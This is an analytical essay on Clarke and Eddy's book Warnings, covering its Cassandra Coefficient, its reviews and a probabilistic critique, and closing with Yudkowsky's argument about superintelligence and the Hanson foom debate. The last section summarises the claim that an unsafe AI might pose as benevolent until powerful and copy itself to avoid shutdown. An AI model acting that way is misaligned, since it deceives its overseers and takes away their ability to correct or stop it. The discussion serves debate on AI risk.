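# Clarke and Eddy's Warnings (2017): Eliezer Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra on AI

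## The book, its authors and how it was received

*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* is a 2017 book by Richard A. Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House national security officials, about experts who foresee disasters but cannot get anyone to act. The first half covers seven people whose warnings came true, and the second half covers seven whose warnings were still unresolved in 2017. One of the latter is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that artificial intelligence far beyond human ability could end humanity. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has worked on the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Clarke and Eddy examine him as a possible Cassandra but do not conclude that he is right.

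### The authors

Clarke worked on national security under Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and both Presidents Bush, and in 1998 he became the government's national coordinator for counterterrorism. Four days after George W. Bush took office in January 2001, Clarke sent a memo asking for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda. In June he asked for a transfer because he thought the new administration did not take terrorism seriously enough. The meeting took place on 4 September, a week before the 9/11 attacks. Clarke said on The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, that he had also asked senior officials to imagine hundreds of Americans dead in the streets and to think what they would then wish they had done.

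Clarke gives two explanations for why the incoming officials ignored his warnings. They had an agenda (Iraq, Russia, China and arms control) that they did not want to change, and they could not believe in a kind of attack that had never happened before. The second explanation is somewhat oversimplified, since Ramzi Yousef had tried to blow up the World Trade Center in 1993. In the book, Clarke and Eddy call these problems "agenda inertia" and "initial occurrence syndrome", and use them to explain why officials ignored other people's warnings too.

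Clarke and Eddy say in *Warnings* that September 11 is not the reason they took up the subject. They point out that by 2001 many others, including the director of the CIA, were also warning about al-Qaeda, and that none of them could name the time, place or method. The point is fair, and it makes Clarke a poor fit for the book's pattern of a lone expert whom other experts doubt. His experience still shows in the book. The authors hold that a society must first hear a warning, then believe it, then act on it. In their account of 2001, officials heard the warnings, did not fully believe them, and did not act. Clarke knows from experience how a warning can go unheeded in government, and he has a personal reason to side with the person giving it.

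Eddy was a director on the National Security Council staff in the late 1990s and now heads Ergo, a business intelligence firm. He told InsideHook (*‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book*, 2017) about a formative encounter in a bar abroad, where a man approached him, said he was a biological weapons scientist and asked for asylum. Eddy found the man credible, but government specialists replied that the science he described was not yet possible. Eddy says it is possible now.

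### What the authors mean by a Cassandra

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the power to foresee disaster but cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She foretold the fall of Troy, and the Trojans mocked her. She went mad and eventually fell victim to the disaster herself. In everyday speech, a "Cassandra" now means someone who worries too much. Clarke and Eddy want to restore the older sense because Cassandra was right.

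In *Warnings*, a modern Cassandra is an expert in the relevant field who works from data and predicts a specific disaster. Other experts disagree, decision-makers ignore the warning or respond with a token step, and the disaster then happens. Clarke and Eddy call that outcome a "Cassandra event". In a talk for the website Big Think, Clarke ruled out people with premonitions and people who predict all the time and occasionally get one right. He also said that all the Cassandras had hoped to be wrong and had asked their critics to show them the mistake in the data.

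Being right is part of this definition, so nobody can know that a living person meets it. Clarke and Eddy accept this, writing that they do not endorse the predictions of their present-day subjects and leave the verdict to the reader. They offer the Cassandra Coefficient, a checklist of 24 factors that they drew from the past cases and apply to the present-day ones. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, a Pennsylvania Gazette article about the book, Clarke was less careful. He wrote that the country is failing to act on the advice of "those who are very likely to be right", which comes close to endorsing their predictions.

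### Seven disasters and seven open warnings

The past cases are Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of ISIS, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the 2008 financial crisis.

Hurricane Katrina is the clearest case in the book. Ivor van Heerden, a marine scientist from South Africa, became deputy director of Louisiana State University's Hurricane Center in 1998 and began to model the storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, around New Orleans. He concluded that the city's levees were far too weak for a hurricane as powerful as Katrina, which arrived in August 2005. Joshua Sinai wrote in *Warnings* (The Washington Times, 2017) that the federal emergency agencies did not listen. Clarke's explanation, as for every case in the book, is that such a disaster had never happened before. Even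 after the flood, he writes, officials were reluctant to concede that van Heerden had been right. Van Heerden had specified a place and a mechanism, using a model that other engineers could check, and his warning was tested within a few years.

Clarke tells these stories well but sometimes exaggerates. In the Big Think talk he says that the New Orleans Cassandra lost his job for predicting the flood, but his fuller account of van Heerden in The Pennsylvania Gazette doesn't mention this. He also says that someone warned against the Fukushima plant before the company built it. In InsideHook's interview with Eddy, the warning comes from the seismologist Yukinobu Okamura two years before the 2011 tsunami, when the reactors had been running for decades. Both slips make the officials look worse, though the argument holds without them.

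The ISIS chapter is harder to judge. Robert Ford, a career diplomat who speaks fluent Arabic, arrived in Damascus as U.S. ambassador in January 2011, shortly before the uprising against President Bashar al-Assad. He warned the Obama administration that if the United States did not build up the moderate opposition, a terrorist group would fill the vacuum in Syria and Iraq and hold territory that included large cities. InsideHook dates the warning to early 2011, Sinai to late 2012. According to Clarke, Washington found this outlandish because no terrorist group had ever run a state, and experts in Israel, Jordan, Britain and Germany did not foresee it either. By the autumn of 2014, ISIS held about a third of Iraq.

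Sinai doubts Clarke and Eddy's other claim, that arming the Free Syrian Army rebels would have prevented this. He writes that Syria was much more complicated than they allow, and that the rebel army included substantial elements of the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood instead of the hoped-for secular democrats. President Obama had a different objection. The Washington Diplomat's *Ford Doesn’t Mince Words About U.S. Failures in Syria* (2014) reported that he thought it a fantasy that an opposition of former doctors, farmers and pharmacists, whatever arms it received, could beat an army backed by Russia and Iran. Ryan Crocker, an earlier ambassador to Syria, said that Americans had no idea who the rebels outside ISIS were. Ford replied that he had met the fighters many times, that many were former officers, and that the people who denied there was a moderate opposition did not speak Arabic and had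 never been there.

Ford's forecast came true, but his remedy was not tried when he wanted it. A reader can accept a Cassandra's prediction and still have good reasons to reject the proposed remedy. Obama could have turned down Ford's plan without disbelieving his forecast, so "ignored" is not quite the right word for what happened to Ford. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2018) makes a similar complaint about the book's chapter on sea level, remarking that skill at identifying a problem does not imply skill at solving it.

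The seven present-day subjects are artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, sea-level rise, pandemic disease, nuclear winter, the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices connected to a network) and asteroid impacts. Most of the people giving these warnings are scientists at prestigious academic institutions, as Larry Garber noted in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, his 2017 review for the U.S. National Defense University journal PRISM. James Hansen, for example, who expects the sea to rise much faster than the UN's climate panel does, spent decades at NASA and then taught at Columbia University. Yudkowsky is an exception because he is self-taught and works outside the universities.

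### A National Warning Office

Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office so that the search for Cassandras is not left to chance. It would sit in the Executive Office of the President, the group of staff bodies that serve the White House directly. Clarke writes in The Pennsylvania Gazette that senior officials have little time to look for problems beyond the ones already on their desks, and that agencies usually set up an office for a danger only after someone has discovered it. The new office would have a broad, even deliberately vague, mandate to look across all departments for possible disasters that no part of the government is addressing. It would leave ongoing problems such as obesity alone. It would also encourage managers to tolerate dissent from qualified experts, and train a small group of people from every cabinet agency to recognise a good warning.

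*Warnings* describes four kinds of response to a warning that survives scrutiny. Surveillance means watching for signs that the danger is growing, hedging means taking limited precautions in case the warning is right, mitigation means reducing the damage, and prevention means stopping the event. On the podcast, Clarke said a decision-maker might start by monitoring the issue, work out hedging and mitigation plans early, and do more as confirming data come in. Clarke and Eddy offer this as an alternative to "satisficing", their term for answering a grave warning with an inadequate step such as another study. Surveillance is also a form of study, so it avoids satisficing only if someone has decided beforehand which findings would trigger the next step.

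The book's first case gives some reason to doubt that a National Warning Office would work. A review after Pearl Harbor recommended that the government appoint a warning officer, and Charles Allen held that post in July 1990. He studied satellite photographs and intercepted communications, concluded that Saddam Hussein was about to invade Kuwait, and wrote what Clarke calls the first warning of war that any holder of the post had issued. CIA officials answered that no Arab nation had ever invaded another and that nobody fights in the desert in July. Allen had direct access to top officials, but his warning was not believed. A National Warning Office would mostly help warnings reach officials, who could still disbelieve them. Bayesian Investor similarly concludes that the office is cheap enough to be worth trying, but that the book gives little hope that it would make much difference.

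No administration appears to have created one by December 2026. The nearest thing is the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress ordered the White House to set up in 2022, according to the online magazine Think Global Health. *White House Launches Pandemic Preparedness Office* (2023), from the blood-banking association AABB, reported that it opened in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and physician. The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none by mid-2025. In July 2026 the Trump administration appointed one official, Sara Brenner, to run it. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former White House official said that nobody could run it as "an army of one". The office covers only pandemics, and Congress ordered it after COVID-19 had struck. Clarke complained about this habit of acting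 only after a disaster.

### Reception

Ecco, an imprint of HarperCollins, published the book on 23 May 2017, and Clarke discussed it that day on the radio programme On Point, in WBUR's *Cautioning Against Future Catastrophes* (2017). Much of the praise came from people connected to the authors. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, gave the publisher a glowing endorsement and also helped Clarke and Eddy found their Cassandra Award. Bill Clinton, for whom Clarke had worked for eight years, recommended the book in August 2017. Open Road Media's website advertises it as a title from Clinton's recommended reading list and as a "Publishers Weekly Bestseller". The bestseller label seems to be based on a chart of Apple e-books by category that Publishers Weekly printed in July 2017.

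That award was to go each year to someone giving a credible warning that others were ignoring. The authors invited the public to nominate candidates and promised the first winner at least $10,000. They appear never to have announced a winner. The book won a silver medal in the 2018 Axiom Business Book Awards.

Hillary Clinton told The New Yorker in September 2017 that "a collective Cassandra", which included her campaign, had warned of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and that the press had thought the warnings were exaggerated. She cited Clarke's point about events that have never happened before. The interference was real, but her campaign stood to gain from the warning, unlike the disinterested expert the book describes. Clarke himself advises asking what a warner would gain from being believed.

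The independent reviews were mostly favourable but did not examine the book very closely. Kirkus Reviews thought it would greatly interest policy specialists, and perhaps general readers less so, and found that the narrative sometimes bogged down in figures and bulleted lists. Freedenberg (2017), writing in the book-trade newsletter Shelf Awareness, recommended it to government and corporate leaders. Sinai called it essential reading despite his doubts about Syria. Bayesian Investor was the harshest, complaining that Clarke and Eddy praise warners for being data-driven but build their own case mostly on anecdotes.

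Garber asked the most useful questions about policy. He was surprised that two veterans of the National Security Council gave no guidance on how to rank the new threats against those from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which already take up most of senior officials' time. Money is also limited, and he observed that governments tend to put education or extreme poverty ahead of guarding against an asteroid strike, and that they settle such questions by political bargaining.

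Clarke and Eddy's proposal for an office that handles only the dangers nobody else is addressing partly solves the problem of ranking warnings against other threats. The office would not have to compete with the officials who watch Russia, and surveillance and modest hedging cost little enough that a government could do both for several threats at once. But a president still has to choose once a warner asks for something expensive, or for something that would put the country at a disadvantage against a rival. The Cassandra Coefficient rates warnings without weighing them against the rest of the national security budget.

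Garber also objected that the book gives little space to global governance, although every threat in its second half is international. He 

mentioned in particular the need for new norms on the use of artificial intelligence, the internet and gene editing in war and peace. Clarke and Eddy answer this objection less fully. Clarke's article calls for a system to identify Cassandras "nationally and globally", and the book's last chapter includes advice on persuading other nations to act. But the only institution they describe in any detail would sit in the White House and have no authority over laboratories or governments in other countries.

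## The Cassandra Coefficient and whether it can pick out true warnings

The Cassandra Coefficient groups its 24 factors under four components: the warning, the decision-makers who would have to act on it, the person giving it, and the critics who reject it. Sinai explains in his review that the analyst uses the factors to rate each component high, medium, low or absent. Clarke and Eddy insist that this is not a formula, and according to Garber, they want analysts to judge the factors subjectively. Two careful people can therefore rate the same warning differently, and there is no total score to show which of them is right.

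### The 24 factors

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, named all 24 factors in his review and marked whether each one supported the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. He did not sort them by component. Clarke, Eddy and Sinai sorted 16 between them. The other eight are placed here where their meaning suggests: response availability, invisible obvious, profiles in cowardice, satisficing, inability to discern the unusual, orthogonal thinker, non-expert rejection and the "now is not the time" fallacy.

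| Component | Factor | Meaning | McCluskey on Madoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Response availability | Something could be done about the danger | Supports |
| | Initial occurrence syndrome | Nothing like it has happened before | Does not |
| | Erroneous consensus | Most experts agree, wrongly, that there is no danger | Does not |
| | Magnitude overload | The disaster is too big to take in | Unclear |
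| | Outlandishness | The prediction sounds like a film plot | Unclear |
| | Invisible obvious | The danger is so familiar that people stop noticing it | Unclear |
| Decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody clearly has the job of acting | Does not |
| | Agenda inertia | Leaders stick to the plans they came in with | Does not |
| | Complexity mismatch | Leaders cannot follow the science or mathematics | Supports, with a question mark |
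| | Ideological response rejection | Leaders dislike the remedy, so they reject the warning | Unclear |
| | Profiles in cowardice | Leaders are afraid to act | Supports |
| | Satisficing | Leaders answer with a token step | Supports |
| | Inability to discern the unusual | Leaders miss what sets this warning apart from routine ones | Unclear |
| Warner | Proven technical expert | Has a record of work in the field | Supports |
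| | Off-putting personality | Annoys the people who need persuading | Supports |
| | Data-driven | Argues from evidence | Supports |
| | Orthogonal thinker | Comes at the problem from an unusual angle | Does not |
| | Questioner | Doubts what most people believe | Supports |
| | Sense of personal responsibility | Feels obliged to speak up | Supports |
| | High anxiety | Habitually looks for what could go wrong | Unclear |
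| Critics | Scientific reticence | Will not draw a conclusion before the usual proof is in | Does not |
| | Personal or professional investment | Stand to lose money or reputation if the warning is right | Does not |
| | Non-expert rejection | Dismiss the warning without knowing the field | Supports |
| | "Now is not the time" fallacy | Want to deal with the danger later | Does not |

Most of the factors listed under the warning and the decision-makers are reasons why people fail to act. In his Big Think talk on the Coefficient, Clarke illustrates outlandishness with David Morrison, a NASA scientist who warns about asteroids. People giggle at the subject, partly because they have seen Bruce Willis blow up an asteroid in a film. Morrison answers that asteroids have hit the Earth many times, though seldom while there were people on it. Clarke illustrated diffusion of responsibility with the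 credit bureau Equifax, in a talk covered by MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. A data scientist at Equifax repeatedly told the company that hackers could get in, but several people shared responsibility for acting on it.

In ideological response rejection, people reject a warning because they object to the remedy it calls for. If the sea is about to rise by several metres, governments will have to spend and regulate, so a politician who came to office to cut spending has a motive to doubt the forecast. Clarke told The Jordan Harbinger Show that he thinks this kind of resistance is mostly conscious, whereas initial occurrence syndrome is subconscious and stops being convincing as soon as anyone says it aloud.

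### Clarke's profile of the warner

Clarke calls the warner the most important of the four components. On Big Think he says that the way to predict the future is to find people who can do it. He describes them as internationally recognised experts who have typically never predicted a disaster before. They usually run the programme that collects the data, and they spot a pattern that their colleagues miss. They feel a personal duty to warn people. When nobody listens, they become more strident, which puts people off further.

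Eddy gave a similar list on James Altucher's *Why Warnings Matter (A Podcast About the Future)*, comparing such people to sheepdogs who think it is their job to protect the flock. An Israeli psychiatrist told Clarke that they have "sentinel intelligence", which he associates with anxious but high-functioning people. In a restaurant, they smell smoke before anyone else and pull the fire alarm at once. Anxiety should make someone quicker both to notice real dangers and to report imaginary ones, so it is weak evidence that a given warning is true.

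Several of the book's subjects do not fit the profile very well. Clarke calls Harry Markopolos, who warned about Madoff, "a nobody". James Hansen, the climate scientist, told Congress in 1988 that human action was changing the climate, long before his current warning about the sea. Laurie Garrett, who warns about pandemics, was a radio reporter in San Francisco when she recognised, early in the AIDS epidemic, that the disease was contagious.

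Clarke does say "typically", so these aren't outright contradictions. But the preference for people with no earlier predictions is odd in itself, and it is not one of the 24 factors. It screens out the pundit who forecasts a crash every year, but it also favours people with no forecasting record to check, when the obvious question about earlier predictions is how many came true.

### Clarke's test for the critics

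The critics component comes closest to testing the warning itself. Clarke asks whether critics say the warner collected the wrong data, collected it badly or analysed it wrongly, or whether they reject the warning out of hand. He is suspicious of paid critics, such as the experts the tobacco industry hired to say smoking was harmless. Clarke says true Cassandras ask for criticism of their data, and he told his MIT audience that other experts could never prove their data wrong.

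His main example is Hansen. The UN's climate panel expected roughly a metre of sea-level rise by 2100, and Hansen, as Clarke reports him, expects six to nine metres. Clarke asked other experts what was wrong with Hansen's data. None said that the data were wrong. They said that he was making leaps of faith and was not following the scientific method, under which other researchers repeat an experiment to see whether they get the same result. Clarke took this back to Hansen, who asked whether he was supposed to melt Greenland several times. Hansen can only run simulations, and by the time the real ice sheet has settled the matter it will be too late to do anything. Clarke and Eddy call the critics' attitude "scientific reticence". (Garber describes it as a fault in a warner who rushes ahead without complete data, but in Clarke's account it is the critics who are reticent.)

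Hansen's reply answers the demand for a repeated experiment but not the complaint about "leaps of faith", which concerns the step from the data to the forecast. A simulation can start from good measurements and still be wrong about how fast ice melts. Clarke lists faulty analysis as a proper criticism, so Hansen's critics may have passed his test. It would also help to know exactly what they were criticising, because Clarke gave the date for the six-to-nine-metre rise as 2100 on The Jordan Harbinger Show and as 2050 or 2075 at MIT, and the date greatly affects how plausible the forecast is.

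Another problem is that Clarke puts the burden of proof on those who hear a warning. IBM's security blog quotes him as telling a Harvard Business Review podcast that "it's our obligation to disprove" a warning, and that anyone who can't disprove it has to keep an eye on it. He applies this rule very broadly. He told Jordan Harbinger that he could not disprove a theory that someone had murdered the journalist Michael Hastings, who died in a car crash, and that this bothered him. He also could not disprove a theory that one of the Oklahoma City bombers had met Ramzi Yousef in the Philippines, so on that one "the jury is still out".

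In the same interview he discussed the Trump administration's claim that three to five million people had voted fraudulently in 2016. He asked to see the data, found that there was none and dismissed the claim. Asking for data is a much better standard than asking whether a claim can be ruled out. Hardly anybody can disprove a secret meeting in the Philippines, and a government doesn't have time to watch everything it can't rule out.

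### Scoring the Madoff warnings

Markopolos, a Boston accountant, heard about the returns that Madoff's clients were getting and worked out how improbable they were. Madoff said that he invested in the stock market, but his fund went up year after year, even when the market went down. Markopolos also noticed, as Eddy told James Altucher, that Madoff claimed to be trading more options (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price) than existed in the market.

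By Clarke's count, Markopolos went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, six times without success. Madoff had been chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange and gave money to many charities. Clarke thinks the SEC's lawyers could not follow the mathematics and would have paid more attention if someone they knew from law school had introduced him. Eddy says the lawyers found Markopolos obnoxious.

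McCluskey finds the explanation about mathematics misleading. The SEC could have noticed that many finance experts distrusted Madoff, and those experts could have suggested simple ways to catch him in a lie. The options seem to be a good example, since a regulator could ask who was on the other side of the trades without using statistics. McCluskey also has some sympathy for the SEC. Madoff was skilled enough to have got rich legally, so he did not look like the usual con man, and McCluskey thinks nobody outside had found evidence that would justify an arrest.

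When McCluskey applied the Coefficient to the Madoff case, he found clear support for the warnings in one of the six factors under the warning (which he rated low overall), three of the seven under the decision-makers (moderate), five of the seven under the warner (high) and one of the four under the critics (low). He concluded that the book's advice would have led him to give the warnings somewhat low priority. The warnings were correct, and Madoff is one of the seven cases from which Clarke and Eddy derived the method.

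This is one sceptical reader's scoring, and McCluskey expects Clarke and Eddy would dispute parts of it. They could also say that the warner counts for most and that Markopolos scored high there. But the four ratings come with no rule for how much extra weight to give the warner, so the same result could justify a full investigation or just a polite letter. McCluskey also started to apply the criteria to several other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide" (a joke warning about water), and reached only a "maybe" each time.

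### True warnings and ignored warnings

The reviewers don't agree on what the Coefficient is supposed to measure. Freedenberg says it assesses the risk that decision-makers will ignore a prediction, while IBM's blog says it assesses the likelihood of the predicted event. In *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy want it to do both, so a high score suggests someone "whose warning is likely accurate, but is at risk of being ignored". I think most of the method's problems come from combining the two.

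Expertise and good data bear on whether a warning is true. Agenda inertia and diffusion of responsibility only help to explain why officials might ignore a true warning, and officials have agendas whether the warning is true or false. Someone who predicts an alien invasion would score high on outlandishness, magnitude overload and initial occurrence syndrome, and quite possibly on off-putting personality. Some of these factors arguably make a warning less likely to be true, since most things that have never happened will not happen next year either. Others can be applied only after deciding that the warner is right, because they involve calling a consensus "erroneous" or a request to wait a "fallacy".

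A trait shared by most true warnings does little to identify them if most false warnings share it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 warnings are true, and that 90% of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones have a trait such as describing an unprecedented danger. That makes 9 true warnings and 792 false ones with the trait, so learning that a warning has it raises the chance that the warning is true from 1% to 9 in 801, or about 1.1%.

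Another trait might appear in fewer of the true warnings, 80%, but in only 10% of the false ones. For example, independent experts might have checked the analysis and found no mistake. This time 8 true warnings and 99 false ones have the trait, so the chance that a warning with it is true rises to 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. A trait's usefulness depends on how much more common it is among true warnings than among false ones. Combining weak traits does not help much. Seven independent traits, each found in 90% of true warnings and 80% of false ones, would together bring the chance to only about 2.3%, while two like the one above would bring it to about 39%.

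Clarke and Eddy's past cases can supply only half of these figures. They chose the seven cases because the warners had turned out to be right, so the cases may show that true warners are often anxious or abrasive, but not how often false warners are. Clarke says that the Coefficient works "pretty well" on the seven, which is to be expected because he and Eddy derived it from them.

The book praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but McCluskey, who chooses investments for a living, says that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company. He ignores most of them because the good warnings look too much like the bad ones. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader who commented on Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette, wrote that he could start a blog for every major city in the world and predict a severe slump in each. He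 would be right about a few cities, but nobody should call him a genius for it.

The book gives little attention to failed warnings. Its examples include the Y2K bug, which people feared would crash computers when the year 2000 began, and the "population bomb", a prediction of growing famines from the 1970s onwards. Y2K is a debatable failure, since companies and governments spent years fixing their software beforehand, and a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm. The population bomb is a more useful example because its best-known advocate, Paul Ehrlich, was a Stanford biologist with data and a strong sense of duty, and he was still wrong about the famines. Readers would have learned more from a full comparison of Ehrlich and van Heerden than from another true warning.

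The Fukushima chapter begins such a comparison. Many people warned that Japan's tsunami precautions were inadequate, and officials believed at least one of them and protected a nuclear site properly. The only difference McCluskey could find was that the successful warner seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

### Deciding what deserves a closer look

Clarke and Eddy have a good reply to much of this. They present the method in *Warnings* as a way to judge which warnings "deserve a closer listen". On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Clarke said that experts from the warner's field and related ones would then examine the data, try to replicate the results and collect more data. If they can't credibly fault the data, monitoring and planning begin. A 7.5% chance of a catastrophe is easily worth a few weeks of some experts' time, and a National Warning Office could organise the work.

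The reply works only if the first sift removes most of the false warnings. In the invented example, sifting by the weak trait still leaves 801 of the 1,000 warnings. Sifting by the strong one leaves 107, but also removes two true warnings. Clarke and Eddy would therefore do better to begin with expertise, data and the critics' arguments, and to keep the factors about agendas and cowardice for later, when they want to know why nobody has acted. They would then rely mainly on the expert review to tell true warnings from false ones. That suits a case like Madoff's, where the SEC could have checked the trades, but it is harder when the experts have no agreed way to test the prediction.

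McCluskey recommends that readers who want data-driven advice about forecasting go to Philip Tetlock instead. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks people for numerical probabilities on questions with a clear deadline, and scores the answers when the deadline passes. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so a lower average is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Because Tetlock scores everybody's forecasts, including the wrong ones, he avoids the selection problem. In his early work, experts who were confident in one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. That is a problem for the Cassandra Coefficient, which looks for people with unusual faith in their own analysis.

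Scoring requires many questions that resolve fairly soon. A warning about a single unprecedented disaster decades away provides only one, and its answer may come too late to be useful. A good record on next year's elections might also be weak evidence of good judgment about asteroids. But a warner can often say what should happen along the way if the theory is correct. Hansen could give a probability that Greenland will lose a certain amount of ice in the next five years, and his critics could do the same. Clarke already wants governments to watch for confirming data, and with forecasts of this kind they would also know in advance which data would count against the warning.

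## What the book says about Yudkowsky and superintelligence

Clarke did not at first want artificial intelligence in the book. He recalls in his Big Think talk that he thought "if a computer acts up, you can unplug it". Eddy persuaded him by pointing out that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. None of the three was an AI researcher, but Clarke agreed that their concern was reason enough to look for an expert who was predicting a disaster, and he and Eddy found Yudkowsky.

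Clarke and Eddy chose the issue first and then looked for someone who was warning about it, as they did for the other present-day cases. So they did not use the Cassandra Coefficient to pick Yudkowsky's warning out of the many in circulation. Three famous men brought the issue to their attention, and without them Clarke might well have left it out. A search for somebody who predicts an AI disaster was also likely to find one, whatever most researchers thought. The search could have ended instead with Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley, who was making a similar argument and had the academic credentials that Yudkowsky lacks.

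To his credit, Clarke admits that he "didn't understand the issue". He doesn't explain what is wrong with unplugging the computer, but Yudkowsky already had an answer. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argued that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, since it could not achieve its goals if somebody destroyed it first. It might also have copied itself to other computers by then, so unplugging it would work only if people noticed the problem in time and knew where all the copies were.

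The AI case is Chapter 10, "The Computer Scientist: Artificial Intelligence", which opens the second half of the book and is 18 pages long according to the paperback's table of contents. The title fits Yudkowsky loosely, since he never went to college and sometimes introduces himself as a decision theorist. In the opening chapter of *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy promise to work out a Cassandra Coefficient for each present-day case. In a talk on Big Think, Clarke says that Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing method CRISPR, fits several of the factors. He doesn't go through them for Yudkowsky, who gets no rating in the talk or in Clarke and Eddy's own essay on the AI case. McCluskey's review doesn't mention a rating either.

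### The intelligence explosion

Clarke and Eddy wrote that essay as a guest commentary for GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. It shares some wording with the chapter and gives most of the argument they attribute to Yudkowsky, starting with the premise that AI will come to improve itself.

*Warnings* moves loosely from machine learning, in which a program gets better at a task by learning from data, to "computers teaching themselves" and then to superintelligence. But a program can learn from data, as a spam filter does, without being able to redesign itself. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a 2016 interview by the science journalist John Horgan for Scientific American, Yudkowsky was more specific. He imagined an AI that can do computer science as well as the people who built it, and can therefore take over the work of making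 itself smarter.

What happens next depends on how much each improvement helps the AI find another. Suppose an improvement of size δ makes the AI smart enough to find one of size kδ, which leads to one of size k²δ, and so on. The total is δ(1 + k + k² + …). If k is below 1, the total can never exceed δ/(1 − k), and progress peters out. With k at 0.5, for example, the improvements add up to twice the first one. Yudkowsky calls this a "fizzle". If k stays above 1, the improvements keep getting bigger. With k at 1.1, fifty rounds add up to more than 1,100 times the first improvement. In a real AI, k would vary, and an explosion requires it to stay above 1 for many rounds.

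Critics expected AI self-improvement to peter out because the easiest improvements come first. Yudkowsky replied that computer chess had not shown diminishing returns on hardware and software past the human level. He added that humans became much more capable than chimpanzees without vastly bigger brains. Signals in human nerve fibres travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, so the brain's hardware is far from the physical limits, and he saw no reason to think its software was any closer.

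This is good evidence that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but weaker evidence about k. Chess programs improved because people kept working on them and gave them faster computers, and early humans did not redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky conceded that this was "not a simple debate" and referred readers to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an informal paper of his that discusses it at length.

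### How fast it might happen

Even with k above 1, an explosion is sudden only if each round of improvement is quick. Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy, who quote him in GeekWire, that once an AI system seems to be overtaking people, far more intelligent ones are "not very far away". Clarke says on Big Think that the jump could come overnight. Yudkowsky and colleagues were more careful in their 2010 paper, writing that the rate was hard to estimate but might be high because there could be plenty of spare hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed.

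Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the most persistent critic of this premise. He debated Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, and MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their slang for an intelligence explosion in a single AI. Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better ones, which sounds like the start of a runaway process, but he lost most of his funding a few years after the demonstration. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so one team rarely gets far ahead of everyone else.

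Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools may have helped his engineers work faster, but they did not make them smarter. An AI that improves its own intelligence would improve the engineer as well as the tools. The difference is real, but it does not rule out Hanson's picture, because rival AIs could improve themselves at the same time and copy one another's ideas.

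Hanson (2017) restated his objection in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a few months after *Warnings* came out. He argued that society had little reason to work on AI risk yet unless one small team's AI would outgrow the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs, within hours to months. Machines becoming much smarter than people, even soon, would not be reason enough. He thought such rapid growth by a single AI was unlikely.

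A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Some Disjunctive Reasons for Urgency on AI Risk*, objects to that last step, citing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who did not think a foom was very likely but still thought the work was urgent. So a reader could agree with Hanson about speed and still take much of the warning seriously. The warning would then differ from the one in Clarke's talk, where humans might be in control one day and lose it the next.

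### Destruction without hatred

Clarke and Eddy repeat Yudkowsky's best-known line, that an AI neither hates people nor loves them, but could put their atoms to some other use. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and his colleagues explain that people need scarce resources such as energy to survive, and an AI may have other uses for those resources. They dismiss the "robot rebellion" of resentful machines as science fiction. Clarke and Eddy mostly get this right, although they say that Yudkowsky sees the matter "through a Darwinian lens", which makes it sound like a struggle between species. The problem Yudkowsky describes would arise even if the AI had no drive to compete with anyone and its only goal were to make paperclips.

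Horgan suggested to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would be peaceful because it would realise that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky replied that an action can be stupid as a means, but a final goal cannot be stupid in the same way. An AI whose final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible has made no reasoning error, and more intelligence would only make it better at getting them. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) to say which of Yudkowsky's premises he denied, even Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

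Hanson's objection is harder to answer. Firms and governments are more powerful than any individual and, he would say, smarter. We seldom know exactly what motivates them, yet law, competition, social norms and politics keep them largely under control. He saw no clear reason why the same methods should not work on AI.

Yudkowsky answers that these methods depend on a rough balance of power. Cooperation makes sense between parties who can help or hurt each other, but it doesn't protect you from something that can take you apart whatever you do. His argument holds only if one AI gets that far ahead, so the disagreement again depends on how fast the intelligence explosion would be.

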